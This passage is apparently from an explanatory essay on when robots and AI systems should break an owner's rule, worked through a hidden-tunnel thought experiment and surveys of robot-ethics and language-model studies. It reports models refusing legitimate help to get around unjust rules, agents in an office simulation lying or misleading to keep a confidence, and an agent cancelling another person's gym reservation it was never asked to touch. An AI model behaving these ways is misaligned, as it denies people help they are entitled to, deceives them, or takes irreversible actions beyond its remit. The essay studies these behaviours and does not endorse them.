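Whether a robot misses half the emergencies or a fifth of them makes little difference to whether it should be free to break the rule. The rarity of emergencies matters far more, because when they are rare, nearly every occasion is a chance to disclose something wrongly. The rate of wrongful disclosures matters just as much, and it may rise above 2%, because thieves will fake emergencies if they learn which ones make the robot talk.

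In the earlier example for Version A, silence prevented two deaths a year and stopped one life-saving warning in ten years. If the tunnels come up once a day, each careless remark causes 2/365 of a death on average. Over ten years, a robot that judged for itself would save 0.8 lives by giving the warning and cause about 0.4 deaths through about 73 wrongful disclosures, an error rate of 2%. Its judgement would therefore save slightly more lives than silence. If the robot spoke wrongly 5% of the time, it would cause one death and save 0.8 lives, and the governor would do better with a robot that never spoke.

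In Version B, a life is worth so much more than a hidden vault that almost any competent judgement would be better than silence. In Version C, a wrongful shout could kill two hundred people. If the other figures are those in the table's first row, judgement would be better only if the robot shouted wrongly on fewer than about one in 25,000 occasions. By this arithmetic, obedience is better mainly when speaking could itself kill people.

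The figures above describe one robot. If a thousand households each have a servant who wrongly speaks 2% of the time, about twenty servants will slip each week, usually a different twenty. A thousand copies of one robot may all slip in the same week if the same kind of question reaches every house. The average number of slips is the same, so the threshold doesn't change if the harms just add up. But if the town can repair the damage from twenty slips and not from a thousand, each slip in the bad week does more damage. If it does three times as much on average, the threshold in the first row rises from 2.5 to about 7.4.

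Shared errors can also help. Suppose a hundred robots guard the same secret, someone asks each of them about it once, and each has a 2% chance of revealing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one talks is about 87%. If they all make the same errors, it stays at 2%. But two independent robots near the tunnel would both miss the man's danger only 4% of the time, while two copies would both miss it 20% of the time.

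### A robot that learns from its orders

In practice a robot would have to learn what its owner wants, and its errors would depend on how it learned. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this mathematically. The paper begins with the example of a self-driving car, which should give up control when its owner tries to take over because it is going too fast in snow, but not when a child switches on manual driving by accident.

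In their model, a human gives an order at each step, and the robot chooses whether to follow it. Both want the same thing, but only the human knows what it is. Each possible action has features, such as speed and comfort, and the human gives each feature a weight. An action's value is found by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The robot can see the features but not the weights, so it has to infer the weights from the orders.

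The human tends to order the best action but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of an order is proportional to e^(Q/β), where Q is the value of the action and β measures how erratic the human is. If there are two actions and one is better by one unit, the human orders the better one about 88% of the time when β is 0.5 and about 62% of the time when β is 2. As β approaches zero, so does the chance of a mistake.

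Milli and colleagues compare a robot that always follows the latest order with one that estimates the weights from all the orders so far and does whatever is best by that estimate. They call the extra value the second robot achieves its autonomy advantage. They prove that if the robot has a correct model and makes the best use of the evidence, the advantage is never negative on average. Blind obedience is the best policy only if the human never makes mistakes. The more erratic the human is, the larger the advantage eventually becomes, but the longer the robot takes to learn from the orders.

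A robot can serve its owner better by inferring what she wants from many orders than by obeying each one, because her occasional mistakes average out. If she has ordered coffee on fifty mornings and asks for tea on the fifty-first while half asleep, the robot may be right to bring coffee.

But perhaps she has a stomach ache, and the robot's model has no feature for health. The robot would then mistake her order for a slip and override it when it should have obeyed. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacked some relevant features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but still did better than a blindly obedient one.

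A robot that picks the weights that make the human's past orders most likely, without using prior beliefs about those weights, acts the same way even if it has the wrong value for β, the measure of how erratic the human is. It is also at least as obedient to the human's first order as any other robot that learns weights this way, and it follows that order if any weights could make the ordered action the best choice.

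A robot can check its own model by obeying the first ten orders, whatever they are, and testing separately whether each one makes sense under its model. If many don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" in the meantime.

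Version C is a missing-feature problem. A robot that knows about the shaft and the silver, but has never considered that the governor might be hiding people, will think his order is a mistake. But the check wouldn't help much, because the robot has only one order about the tunnels and would need a series of them to test its model.

The model also fits the tunnel imperfectly because its human sees the situation and sometimes chooses badly, whereas the governor may have chosen well but didn't know the man would be there when he gave his order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* says that a robot should always follow a perfectly rational human. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when a human and a machine each see only part of the situation, the machine can have reason to act without waiting for the human's decision, even if the human is perfectly rational.

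Other papers change the form of the game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises earlier models of whether a robot should let itself be switched off. It faults one of them because the robot never learns the human's preferences. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) treats the human as a leader who moves first and the machine as a follower that may refuse.

### Exceptions, questions and open refusals

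A governor who accepts all this can still choose something between blind obedience and free judgement. The simplest option is to write a narrow exception in advance. Schauer describes a "Nuremberg rider", which tells people to follow the rules except where this would produce horrors like those tried at Nuremberg, where the judges rejected "I was only following orders" as a defence. He expects that in normal times people with this rider would act just like people under an absolute rule. One man falling down a shaft is not a horror on that scale, so a robot with the rider would still keep silent at the tunnel.

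The governor could instead let the robot speak only if it can see someone who will die within minutes. This would miss more emergencies than free judgement but cause fewer wrongful disclosures. Suppose that, out of the same 10,000 occasions, the robot now speaks in 50 of the 100 emergencies and wrongly on only about 10 other occasions. This narrow exception is better than total silence if saving a life matters more than 0.2 times as much as avoiding a wrongful disclosure. Free judgement would save 30 more people but cause 188 more wrongful disclosures, so it is better than the narrow exception only if saving a life matters more than about 6.3 times as much. Between those two values, the governor should write the exception.

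Schauer wanted severe punishments to make people wait until they were nearly certain. A robot may not fear punishment, but its makers can set directly how sure it must be before it speaks. Nobody then has to punish honest mistakes, which is what Alexander objected to.

A robot that acts on an exception of this kind may still be obeying its developers. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) notes that the machines in its examples disobey their users, not their developers. If the developers wrote the exception, the robot is following their instructions when it disobeys the governor.

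The governor could also let the robot ask first, by leaving a deputy who knows the reason for the order. If the deputy could stop nine out of ten wrongful disclosures without stopping any real warning, the threshold of 2.5 would fall to about 0.25. The robot has no time to ask the deputy when a man is ten paces from a shaft, but it could have asked the governor, on the day it received the order, what to do if someone was about to fall in. His answer would have settled the matter in Version A. In Version C, he might have refused to explain but told the robot to keep silent even then.

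A robot can also refuse many orders openly instead of acting on its own judgment. If it won't lock a gate, it can say so and leave the gate alone, and the governor can then change his mind or find someone else to lock it. This is harder at the tunnel, because the order is to say nothing and the only refusal that helps the man is to speak.

The robot can still be open about breaking the rule, both before and afterwards. It could warn the governor on the first day that it will shout if someone is about to die, and he could then post a guard at the tunnel or keep the robot away from it. If it does shout, it can tell him when he comes home. He needs these reports to learn how often it speaks wrongly and decide whether to keep trusting its judgement. Schauer suggests that people may underestimate how far one breach of a rule encourages others, and that they could guard against this by giving the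 rule the same weight even when they could break it in secret. If the robot hid its disclosures, the governor could not tell that its error rate had risen from 2% to 10%.

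## Can a robot be built that knows when not to obey?

Engineers have built robots that stop carrying out an order when they need to protect someone, and robots that refuse an order and explain why. Most of the tests involved walking or driving rather than keeping secrets, but the designs are simple enough to work out what each robot would do at the tunnel and what someone would have to tell it first.

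### A robot that looks ten seconds ahead

Alan Winfield's robot, which drives between a hole and a stand-in for a human, dates from 2014. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot access to a simulator that models the robot, anyone near it and the ground around them. Before choosing an action, the robot simulates the ones open to it and scores the danger to everybody involved. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a slow collision and 10 means a fall into the hole. In their example, a human is walking towards the hole and the robot has four options:

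| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide, and nobody falls in |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here some actions are more dangerous for her than others, so the robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her. It doesn't favor standing still for being inaction, because it scores only what happens to her.

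In the experiments, a second robot played the human. It could not sense the hole and drove straight at it. Every half second, the rescuer simulated about thirty actions, each for ten seconds ahead. The rescuer saved the second robot every time by moving into its path, which triggered that robot's obstacle avoidance and made it turn aside.

Then the researchers sent two stand-ins towards the hole at once, from equal distances. Over 33 runs, the rescuer saved at least one in about 58% and both in 9%, and it saved neither in the remaining 14 or so. In one of these failures, the simulator showed the same danger for both stand-ins, so the scores didn't favour rescuing either one. The robot tried to reach both, missed both, and went back to its original route. Its controller also kept no record of its earlier actions, which probably made things worse because a rescue already under way got no priority.

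Noise in the experiment helped the rescuer. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the simulator sometimes detected danger to one stand-in first. The rescuer then set off towards that one, and if it got there early enough, it could go back for the other. A rule to pick one at random and stick with it would presumably have worked more reliably.

Suppose this robot had a voice, and its simulator predicted that a shout would stop a walking man. At the tunnel, the man would score 10 if the robot kept quiet and 0 if it shouted, so the robot would shout. It would do so both in Version A, where the governor's order exists to protect people, and in Version B, where the order protects the governor's silver, because nothing in its design takes the order into account.

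In Version C, where two hundred people are hiding from soldiers, the robot might shout even if it knew about them. The man will fall within ten seconds, but the soldiers may need several minutes to find the gallery, and the robot doesn't look that far ahead. With the same computing power, it could look five minutes ahead only if it simulated a single action.

More computing power would not solve the whole problem. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that simulation can predict physical dangers but is unlikely to be enough to trace how information moves around a small group, such as a family and its health workers. It is much easier for a robot to estimate where a walking man will be in five seconds than to predict whom he will tell about the silver.

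### Breaking off an order

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, added orders to this kind of experiment. One humanoid robot again played the human and could tell another to go to location A or location B. A separate program, the "ethical layer", checked the second robot's plans about once a second.

In the experiment closest to the silence case, the human ordered the robot to go to B and then walked towards A, which was dangerous. The robot interrupted its trip to stop the human, and then went on to B. When A was safe and B was dangerous for the robot, it still went straight to B as ordered.

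For each option, the layer predicts how far from danger the human and the robot would end up and turns each distance, d metres, into a score of 1/(1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))). Ending up on the dangerous spot scores about 0.08, and stopping half a metre away scores about 0.92. If the human is safe and has given no order, the layer adds the two scores. Otherwise it counts only the human's. It takes control when the best option's score exceeds the worst's by more than 0.2. An order that endangers only the robot leaves the human's score the same under every option, so the layer doesn't interfere and the robot obeys.

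When two humans walked towards two dangerous places, the robot went to the slower one, who was farther from danger. Vanderelst and Winfield had not expected this. Stopping the faster one first and then trying to reach the other would have been more sensible, but the layer selected the single action with the best total score and did not plan a second rescue.

Such a robot could break its silence at the tunnel to save the man and resume it the next morning, much as Aquinas would have wanted. But shouting would have to be one of its options. In the experiments, every option was a place to walk to, and at the tunnel the robot is too far away to reach the man. With only those options, it would find none better than the others, so it would keep obeying and the man would fall. Vanderelst and Winfield propose that a later version could search for new options when the first ones turn out badly, such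 as warning a person before opening a door.

An earlier and better-known design could only have made the man's position worse. In 2009 Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech described an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, a software component named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. As Dennis and Fisher explain, it checks each proposed lethal attack against a list of prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoes the attack if any prohibition forbids it or if the obligations don't call for it. If the attack passes, the component looks for the weapon and firing position that would do the least collateral damage. Arkin's group assumed that the weapon could distinguish legitimate targets from other people, and their test scenarios supplied that information.

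A veto can stop a harmful action, but the danger at the tunnel comes from doing nothing. If the robot's makers put the silence order on the list of prohibitions, the component would block the warning. If they left it off, the component would allow a warning but could not prompt one. Arkin later helped adapt the design for conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. That version can step in with a remark or a gesture, for example when it detects raised voices. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, likewise wanted a robot's ethical reasoning to suggest actions as well as forbid them.

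### Five checks before saying yes

A robot can also consider an order before accepting it. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, proposed that a robot should accept an order only if it passes five checks:

1. **Knowledge:** the robot knows how to do what the person asks.
2. **Capacity:** it is physically able to do it.
3. **Priority and timing:** it can do it now.
4. **Social role:** its relationship to this person obliges it to do it.
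5. **Permissibility:** doing it would not violate any moral or other norm.

In one demonstration, a small humanoid robot stood near the edge of a surface. It sat down and stood up when a person told it to. When the person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no surface ahead, so it refused and gave that as its reason. When the person repeated the order, it replied that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and when told again to walk forward, the robot walked off the edge. The published rules make an exception for such a promise, and they include no test of whether the speaker means it.

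A refusal can also clear up a misunderstanding. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, a follow-up paper by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, rewrites Asimov's "Runaround" so that Speedy reports the dangerous gas, Donovan explains that the men may die without the selenium, and Speedy goes to get it. The paper also describes an experiment in which people told a robot to knock over a tower of cans that it had just built. The robot protested and showed signs of distress, but knocked the tower down after three repeated requests. Giving in like this would be a reasonable compromise when only a tower of cans is at stake, but not when obeying could cost someone's life.

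The governor's order would pass all five checks on the day he gave it. The robot knows how to keep quiet, is able to, and works for him, and nobody is in danger yet. To have any chance of saving the man, the robot would have to check the order again when the man appeared and count his fall as an effect of its silence.

Even then, the robot might not speak. In Scientific American, Scheutz describes the rule about harm as one under which the robot is "allowed to not perform" an action that could cause harm. In the formal version, this permission prevents the order from becoming one of the robot's goals. The robot would be free to shout a warning, but it would have no reason to, because the permission doesn't give it the goal of warning anyone.

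Its makers could fix that with a rule requiring it to warn people in danger. Version C would still pose the same problem as it does under Asimov's First Law, because an action is unsafe under the formal rule if it could harm anyone, and both shouting and keeping quiet could do so.

### Proving that a robot breaks rules only when it must

A robot that can break rules might break too many of them. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, wanted assurance that a robot would break a rule only for good ethical reasons, such as saving a life. They used model checking, in which a computer tests whether a statement is true in every possible run of a program.

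They rebuilt Winfield's rescue on a five-by-five grid, with a hole in the middle and two humans who might step towards it at any moment. They couldn't prove that nobody would ever fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. They did prove that if the robot believed a human was in danger and had a safe path to that human, the human did not fall. This was partly luck, because whenever both humans set off at once, the hole cut the robot off from one of them, so it never had to choose which one to save.

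Members of the same group designed a program called Ethan for unmanned aircraft. They noted that human pilots will disregard the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for aircraft, to save a life. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, give the example of an aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. Ethan ranks four kinds of harm, from least to most serious: damaging itself, hitting airport equipment, hitting a person, and hitting an aircraft with people aboard. It has three plans:

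- Turning left risks damaging the aircraft and hitting the runway lights.
- Turning right risks damaging the aircraft and hitting a member of staff.
- Going straight on risks hitting a manned aircraft.

Ethan turns left because it compares the most serious harm that each plan risks. Dennis and colleagues used model checking to show that Ethan accepts one of these harms only when no available plan is more ethical.

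The proof covers only what the program believes. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), a later version of the work, says that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". A robot in Version C that didn't know about the people in the gallery could shout, give them all away, and still satisfy the proof.

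A proof also doesn't show that the programmers wrote the right rules. Dennis and Fisher's *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a smart-home program that followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that, among other things, forbids using something bad as a means to something good. The programmers gave the people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. In the paper's scenario, the house was on fire at night and the people needed light to find their way out. The program would not evacuate them, because turning on the lights counted as a bad means to a good end.

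The robot's makers could easily make the same mistake at the tunnel. Suppose they assign −1 to anyone hearing about the shaft and +10 to saving a life. The man has to hear about the shaft in order to stop, so the program would not let the robot warn him. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a later consequence of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a means of escape. The robot's makers could similarly assign the −1 to what the man might tell other people afterwards.

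Ethan itself would probably keep silent at the tunnel, for a different reason. It treats its ordinary plans as ethical and looks for others only when it has no plan or its current one doesn't work. If the robot's goal is to say nothing about the tunnels, keeping quiet achieves that goal, so it would never compare the harms.

### Who has the last word

Most of this work is at least several years old, and its authors mainly asked when a robot should depart from its instructions. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, also ask when a human should be able to overrule the robot's refusal. They offer a sketch rather than a working system. It gives these answers:

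| Why the machine refuses | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger other people or the surroundings | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It is illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes |
| It would be inefficient | In an emergency |

The paper isn't entirely consistent about danger to the user. Elsewhere it says that nobody should be able to overrule a robot guide dog that refuses to lead its blind owner in front of a car.

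In another of their examples, a passenger on the way to a hospital orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. The taxi refuses, and the passenger forces it to turn. A second passenger, who has no emergency, argues that the street is empty and nobody is watching. The taxi refuses again, because the turn is still illegal. A passenger who overrules the taxi has to understand that the turn breaks the law, and takes on the liability for it.

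Suppose the city banned U-turns on that street because turning cars were hitting oncoming ones. If the street is empty, the first refusal prevents no collision and delays someone who may be dying. The rule is meant to keep people from getting hurt, so the refusal doesn't serve its purpose, and the case is much like Version A.

The taxi still has reason to refuse at first. It can't easily check the passenger's story, a cyclist may come out of a side street, and other drivers expect cars not to turn there. Britain has similar reasons for not letting ordinary motorists cross a red light to make way for an ambulance. The override lets the passenger, who knows about the emergency, reverse a refusal the taxi made without that information. But the passenger can't overrule the taxi if a car is coming, because the turn would endanger other people. So the passenger can force an illegal turn only when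 it looks safe for everyone else, which is also when refusing does the least for the rule's purpose.

Slavkovik and colleagues say that a machine refusing on legal or ethical grounds should cite both the rule and the reasons for it. If the taxi could explain that the city bans U-turns there because cars come fast around the bend, it could then check the bend before refusing, and perhaps make the turn without an argument.

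Another of their robots, a nurse, ignores a patient's request for water because someone nearby seems to be having a cardiac arrest. The robot at the tunnel would presumably ignore the governor's order too, and shout. In Version B, the governor couldn't overrule it even if he were standing beside it, however much he values the silver, because obeying him would let another person die. In Version C, somebody may die whatever the robot does. Slavkovik and colleagues say only that the priorities among different kinds of safety have to depend on the situation.

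The override also works better for a taxi, which can still turn a minute later, than for a secret.

### Telling the robot what the order is for

As published, these designs would all treat Version A and Version B the same way, because none takes account of an order's purpose.

Better weighing wouldn't change this. Michael and Susan Anderson's GenEth, which Dennis and Fisher also describe, learns from professional ethicists' judgements how to weigh considerations against each other. In one test it chose among a simulated robot's actions using considerations such as honouring commitments and minimising harm. At the tunnel it could compare a broken commitment with a death, but that comparison also comes out the same in both versions. The robot can tell the versions apart only if it knows why the governor wants silence.

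Ethan, the aircraft program, could use that information with little change, because it already stores goals separately from the plans for achieving them. In Version A, the goal would be that nobody falls into the shaft, and the plan would be to say nothing about the tunnels. When the man reaches the tunnel, that plan is failing, so Ethan would search for another and could find that shouting would work. In Version B, the goal would be that nobody learns about the silver. The plan is still working, so Ethan would keep silent.

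To save the man in Version B, the robot's makers would have to add a concern for human life, rank it above keeping the secret, and make the program check it even when the plan is working. Default logic also needs someone to supply the priorities.

In Version C, Ethan would treat one death and two hundred deaths as equal, because it checks only whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly. Its makers would have to add numbers and probabilities to it, and somebody would have to tell the robot that people might be hiding there.

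In versions B and C, the governor may not want to tell the robot the reason for his order, because the reason is part of the secret and the robot could give it away. But he could label the order without explaining it. He could say whether the silence protects people who might go into the tunnels, protects property, or protects other people's lives. With the third label, the robot would know that a shout might kill someone, without knowing who was hiding or where. It could hardly work out the label from a single order, since even the learning robot that Milli and colleagues modelled needs a series of orders to infer what its owner wants.

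## What do present AI systems do when a rule and its purpose part?

Present AI systems often recognise that a rule should no longer be followed, but follow it anyway. Most of the evidence concerns language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer in ordinary language and, increasingly, to carry out tasks. The governor could explain to such a system in a sentence why he wanted silence, without needing a label or a table of priorities. It would probably understand him, though it is less clear that it would act on what it understood.

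### Good answers to old stories

Language models do well when they only have to say what a machine ought to do. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had Google's Gemini recall decisions that machines make in 824 works, mainly science fiction, and write alternatives to them. They then tested 51 questions from six works, including "Runaround" and *2001*. Three people marked each answer as desirable or undesirable, and the main results cover the 189 answers on which all three agreed.

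The machines' actions in the stories matched the raters' judgement only 21.2% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether each answer was desirable, it agreed with the raters 79.4% of the time. It did better with a list of principles to apply. It reached 91.0% with Asimov's Three Laws and 95.8%, the top score, with a version that Gemini had revised once to remove ethical problems. Some of the improvement may come from the change in question, because it is easier to judge whether an answer violates a list than whether it is desirable.

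Sermanet and colleagues also had a model label why machines in fiction go wrong. The most common label was misinterpreting directives, at 14.8%. They conclude that this plot doesn't fit modern AI, since a system with broad abilities is unlikely to misunderstand an order in a trivial way.

That may well be right about understanding. But the question based on HAL only describes a computer that must keep a secret above all else, and the model answering it has no secret to keep and nobody to obey. The model had also learned the stories in training. The raters agreed mostly on the easier answers.

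### Asking a machine how to break a rule

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested what models do when a person asks for help getting around a rule. They used a language model to write 1,290 requests. The rule was fair in the control cases but did not deserve to be obeyed in the others, for example because its maker had no right to impose it or because an employer had changed it retroactively. Automated checks removed any case in which a reasonable person might have defended the rule.

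The researchers sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families. The models helped in 4.2% of the control cases and 24.6% of the others. In the remaining 75.4%, they refused or offered sympathy and general information that didn't help the user do what he asked about. So the models distinguish bad rules from good ones, but not by much.

Version A, where obeying the silence order would kill one of the people it protects, is what the researchers call a justified exception. In these cases the rule and its application are sound, but the user has a strong reason, such as urgency, to break it. Models helped least often in this group, in 22.7% of cases, compared with 32.9% when the authority behind the rule was illegitimate. Pattison and colleagues suggest that models may recognise an illegitimate authority more easily than a fault in a rule's content or application.

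In 57.5% of the cases with a bad rule or a good exception, the models' answers included a discussion of whether the rule still deserved obedience. More than half of the refusals did too. The true figures are probably lower, because the model that scored the answers counted such discussions more readily than human reviewers did.

The risk of misuse explains only part of the refusals. About 57% of these requests needed knowledge that someone else could use to do harm, such as how to defeat a security system. The models still refused the other requests 59.6% of the time.

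However, the models in this test were giving advice and were not bound by the rule themselves. It is as if the governor's human servant asked a chatbot how to warn the man without the governor finding out. If the chatbot refuses, she can still warn him herself by shouting. A chatbot also can't check a user's story, and someone who wants to rob the vault could tell the same one as the servant. This makes some refusals more sensible than they look, although it hardly excuses refusing a journalist who wants to evade an authoritarian government's censors.

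A more helpful model isn't necessarily better at telling which requests deserve help. xAI's Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests that deserved help, but also with 33.5% of the control requests. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 such requests deserve help. The average model would help with 25 of those and with 38 of the other 900, while Grok 4 would help with 58 and about 302. For each additional request it rightly helped with, Grok 4 would wrongly help with about eight more. If half of the requests deserved help, that number would fall to slightly less than one. As with the robot that judges for itself, the better policy depends on how common the real exceptions are.

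### Keeping a secret by misleading people

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) comes closer to the silence case, because its models are themselves ordered to keep information confidential. It simulates an office in which AI agents divide up work for four employees over Slack, a messaging service. Alice and Carol have both told colleagues in private that they won't work with Bob, who has harassed them, but one of them has to join him on a task. Each woman's agent reads her messages, is broadly instructed to handle the staffing, and must not "reveal or even hint at" anything she shared privately. The agent that chairs the discussion keeps asking what the real obstacle is.

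Alice's agent can tell the truth and betray her confidence, or give a misleading reason. It can also refuse to explain, which blocks the work unless Carol's agent gives way, or it can accept the task with Bob. The researchers ran seven models whose developers have published their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and varied how strongly the instructions demanded confidentiality. Each row covers 140 agents:

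| Confidentiality instruction | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made a false claim | Misled with true statements | Did not deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| Medium | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strong | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

The instruction led fewer agents to give away the secret, but more of them deceived people, though nobody had told them to. Some kept the secret honestly by declining to explain. More often, agents said that Alice was well suited to the other task, when her messages showed that she wasn't prepared for it.

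For the open-weight models, the researchers could also read the reasoning each model writes before answering. Of the 41 agents that made false claims under the medium instruction, 20 had first noted in their reasoning that the claim was false. Eighteen of those then argued the doubt away, and 12 came to treat the claim as true. In another run, the researchers added "never lie on Alice's behalf" to the strong instruction. The number of agents making false claims stayed about the same (30 out of 100, against 28 without the addition), but the number that did so without first noting that the claim was false rose from 9 to 16.

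The agents that revealed the secret often followed the letter of their instruction. Just before posting, they tended to check whether the message contained Bob's name or mentioned an incident. Then they posted something like "the pairing on that ticket is a hard constraint for me" in a channel that Bob reads. Leaving out the name is a reasonable way to keep a secret in most conversations, but here anyone in the channel could still work it out.

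Two commercial models behaved somewhat differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases, but when a colleague's meeting request gave it a ready-made excuse, it used the excuse in 8 of 10 runs. Those runs used the strong instruction, which may explain part of the change. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made false claims in only 4 of 20 cases but misled with true statements in 11.

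These results all come from one office scenario with no life at risk, so the percentages don't carry over to the tunnel. But they suggest a danger the governor may not have thought of, which is that the robot might lie to keep the secret. Suppose the man with the lantern asks it what is in there. If it refuses to answer, a cautious man might take that as a warning. If it says the place is only an old storeroom, because that keeps the secret better, he will walk in with more confidence. A governor who demands silence from such a system should probably also tell it that refusing to answer is acceptable.

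Taraz and colleagues also recount a real incident from August 2026, in which an agent went wrong by pursuing a purpose too freely. A man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled another member's reservation. He hadn't asked it to do that, and it couldn't undo the cancellation.

### When a machine judges whether a machine broke the rules

Developers often use one model to judge whether another has followed the rules, and may train the second model on the verdicts. If the judge applies a rule too literally, the second model can learn to do the same.

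Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, found a clear example in an older version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for its models. One rule told a model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. Most models scored badly on it. The judges' explanations showed that they had marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. The judges had enforced the limit on advice even where it worked against the rule's purpose of preventing harm. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule as well as the judges.

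A judge can also be too lenient. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six models judge 500 conversations against 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec, given either one at a time or all together. Depending on the judge, verdicts on 65% to 79% of the rules differed noticeably between the two settings, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency when the judge had all the rules. In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the AI recommended trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule about regulated advice, but none when given the whole set.

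The more rules there were, the more often the verdict on the whole set contradicted the verdicts on rules judged separately. This happened in roughly 10 to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40 to 80% with all 57. The overall verdict nearly always fitted the single-rule verdicts that a judge gave in the same response, so the contradictions arose mainly because judges read each rule differently when judging it alongside others, not because they combined the verdicts incorrectly.

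Leniency of this kind isn't always a mistake. Liao and colleagues count a set of rules as broken whenever any rule in it is broken. In Version B, where silence protects the governor's silver, a warning breaks the rule about secrets and silence breaks the rule about saving lives. A judge that applied each rule separately would condemn the robot whatever it did, but one that considered both together might reasonably excuse the warning. Lawyers also read a statute as a whole, as Liao and colleagues point out. But the judge's output doesn't show which rule it has relaxed or why, and in the melatonin case no competing duty is apparent.

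The effect on the two rules that matter most at the tunnel, respecting the letter and spirit of instructions and preventing imminent harm, is less clear. The paper lists both among the rules that the judges relaxed, but its chart also shows that at least one judge applied them more strictly alongside other rules. Making a judge go through the rules one by one helped three of the six models and made two worse. Training a judge to be consistent and rewriting the rules both worked better.

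Some AI judges are designed to lean towards caution. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that checks medical answers from other AI systems and calls an answer unsafe if missing information leaves a serious concern unresolved. It judges safety, compliance and ethics separately, so an answer can pass one test and fail another. One example in the report is advice to call a clinical study "quality improvement" so that it can skip ethics review. The new name might avoid the wording of a research rule, but the patients would face the same risks, so the model has to check whether the study still needs approval and informed consent.

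A cautious default works when there is a safe alternative, such as sending the patient to a doctor. In Version C, where two hundred people may be hiding in the side gallery, a judge of this kind would have to label both shouting and staying silent unsafe.

### What the developers ask for

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new text discusses at length the need to follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions. He quotes a passage which says that a model that follows instructions only literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed", namely in cases that the people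 instructing it didn't foresee. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should raise what a person may have overlooked and let that person decide.

The first half of this is similar to Plato's example of the physician and Aristotle's of the absent lawmaker, but the second half assumes that the person is there to decide.

Suppose the town runs a helpline on one of OpenAI's models. The governor set it up, which makes him a "developer" under the Model Spec, and he told it never to mention the tunnels. One night the man with the lantern writes that he is at the mouth of a tunnel and about to go in.

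In Version A, the spirit of the governor's instruction favours a warning, and the passage about unforeseen cases supports one. The model can't ask the governor what he wants, but it hardly needs to guess if he has said that he wants people to stay alive.

In Version B, the wording and the purpose of his instruction both require silence, so the answer has to come from a rule that outranks him. The encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* lists five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root rules, OpenAI's system messages, developers, users, and defaults that context can override. Liao and colleagues place the rule about preventing imminent harm at the root level of the earlier Model Spec. A developer's order to stay silent would therefore give way to that rule, as the governor's order gives way to the First Law in Asimov's ranking.

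The part of the rule that caused trouble over CPR, which required the model to give generic safety advice that is common knowledge, would be useful here. The helpline could write, "Don't go in. Old mines often have hidden shafts." This might well keep the man out without revealing anything about the vault. It would be less helpful to someone already hanging from the boards, who needs to know exactly where the ledge is.

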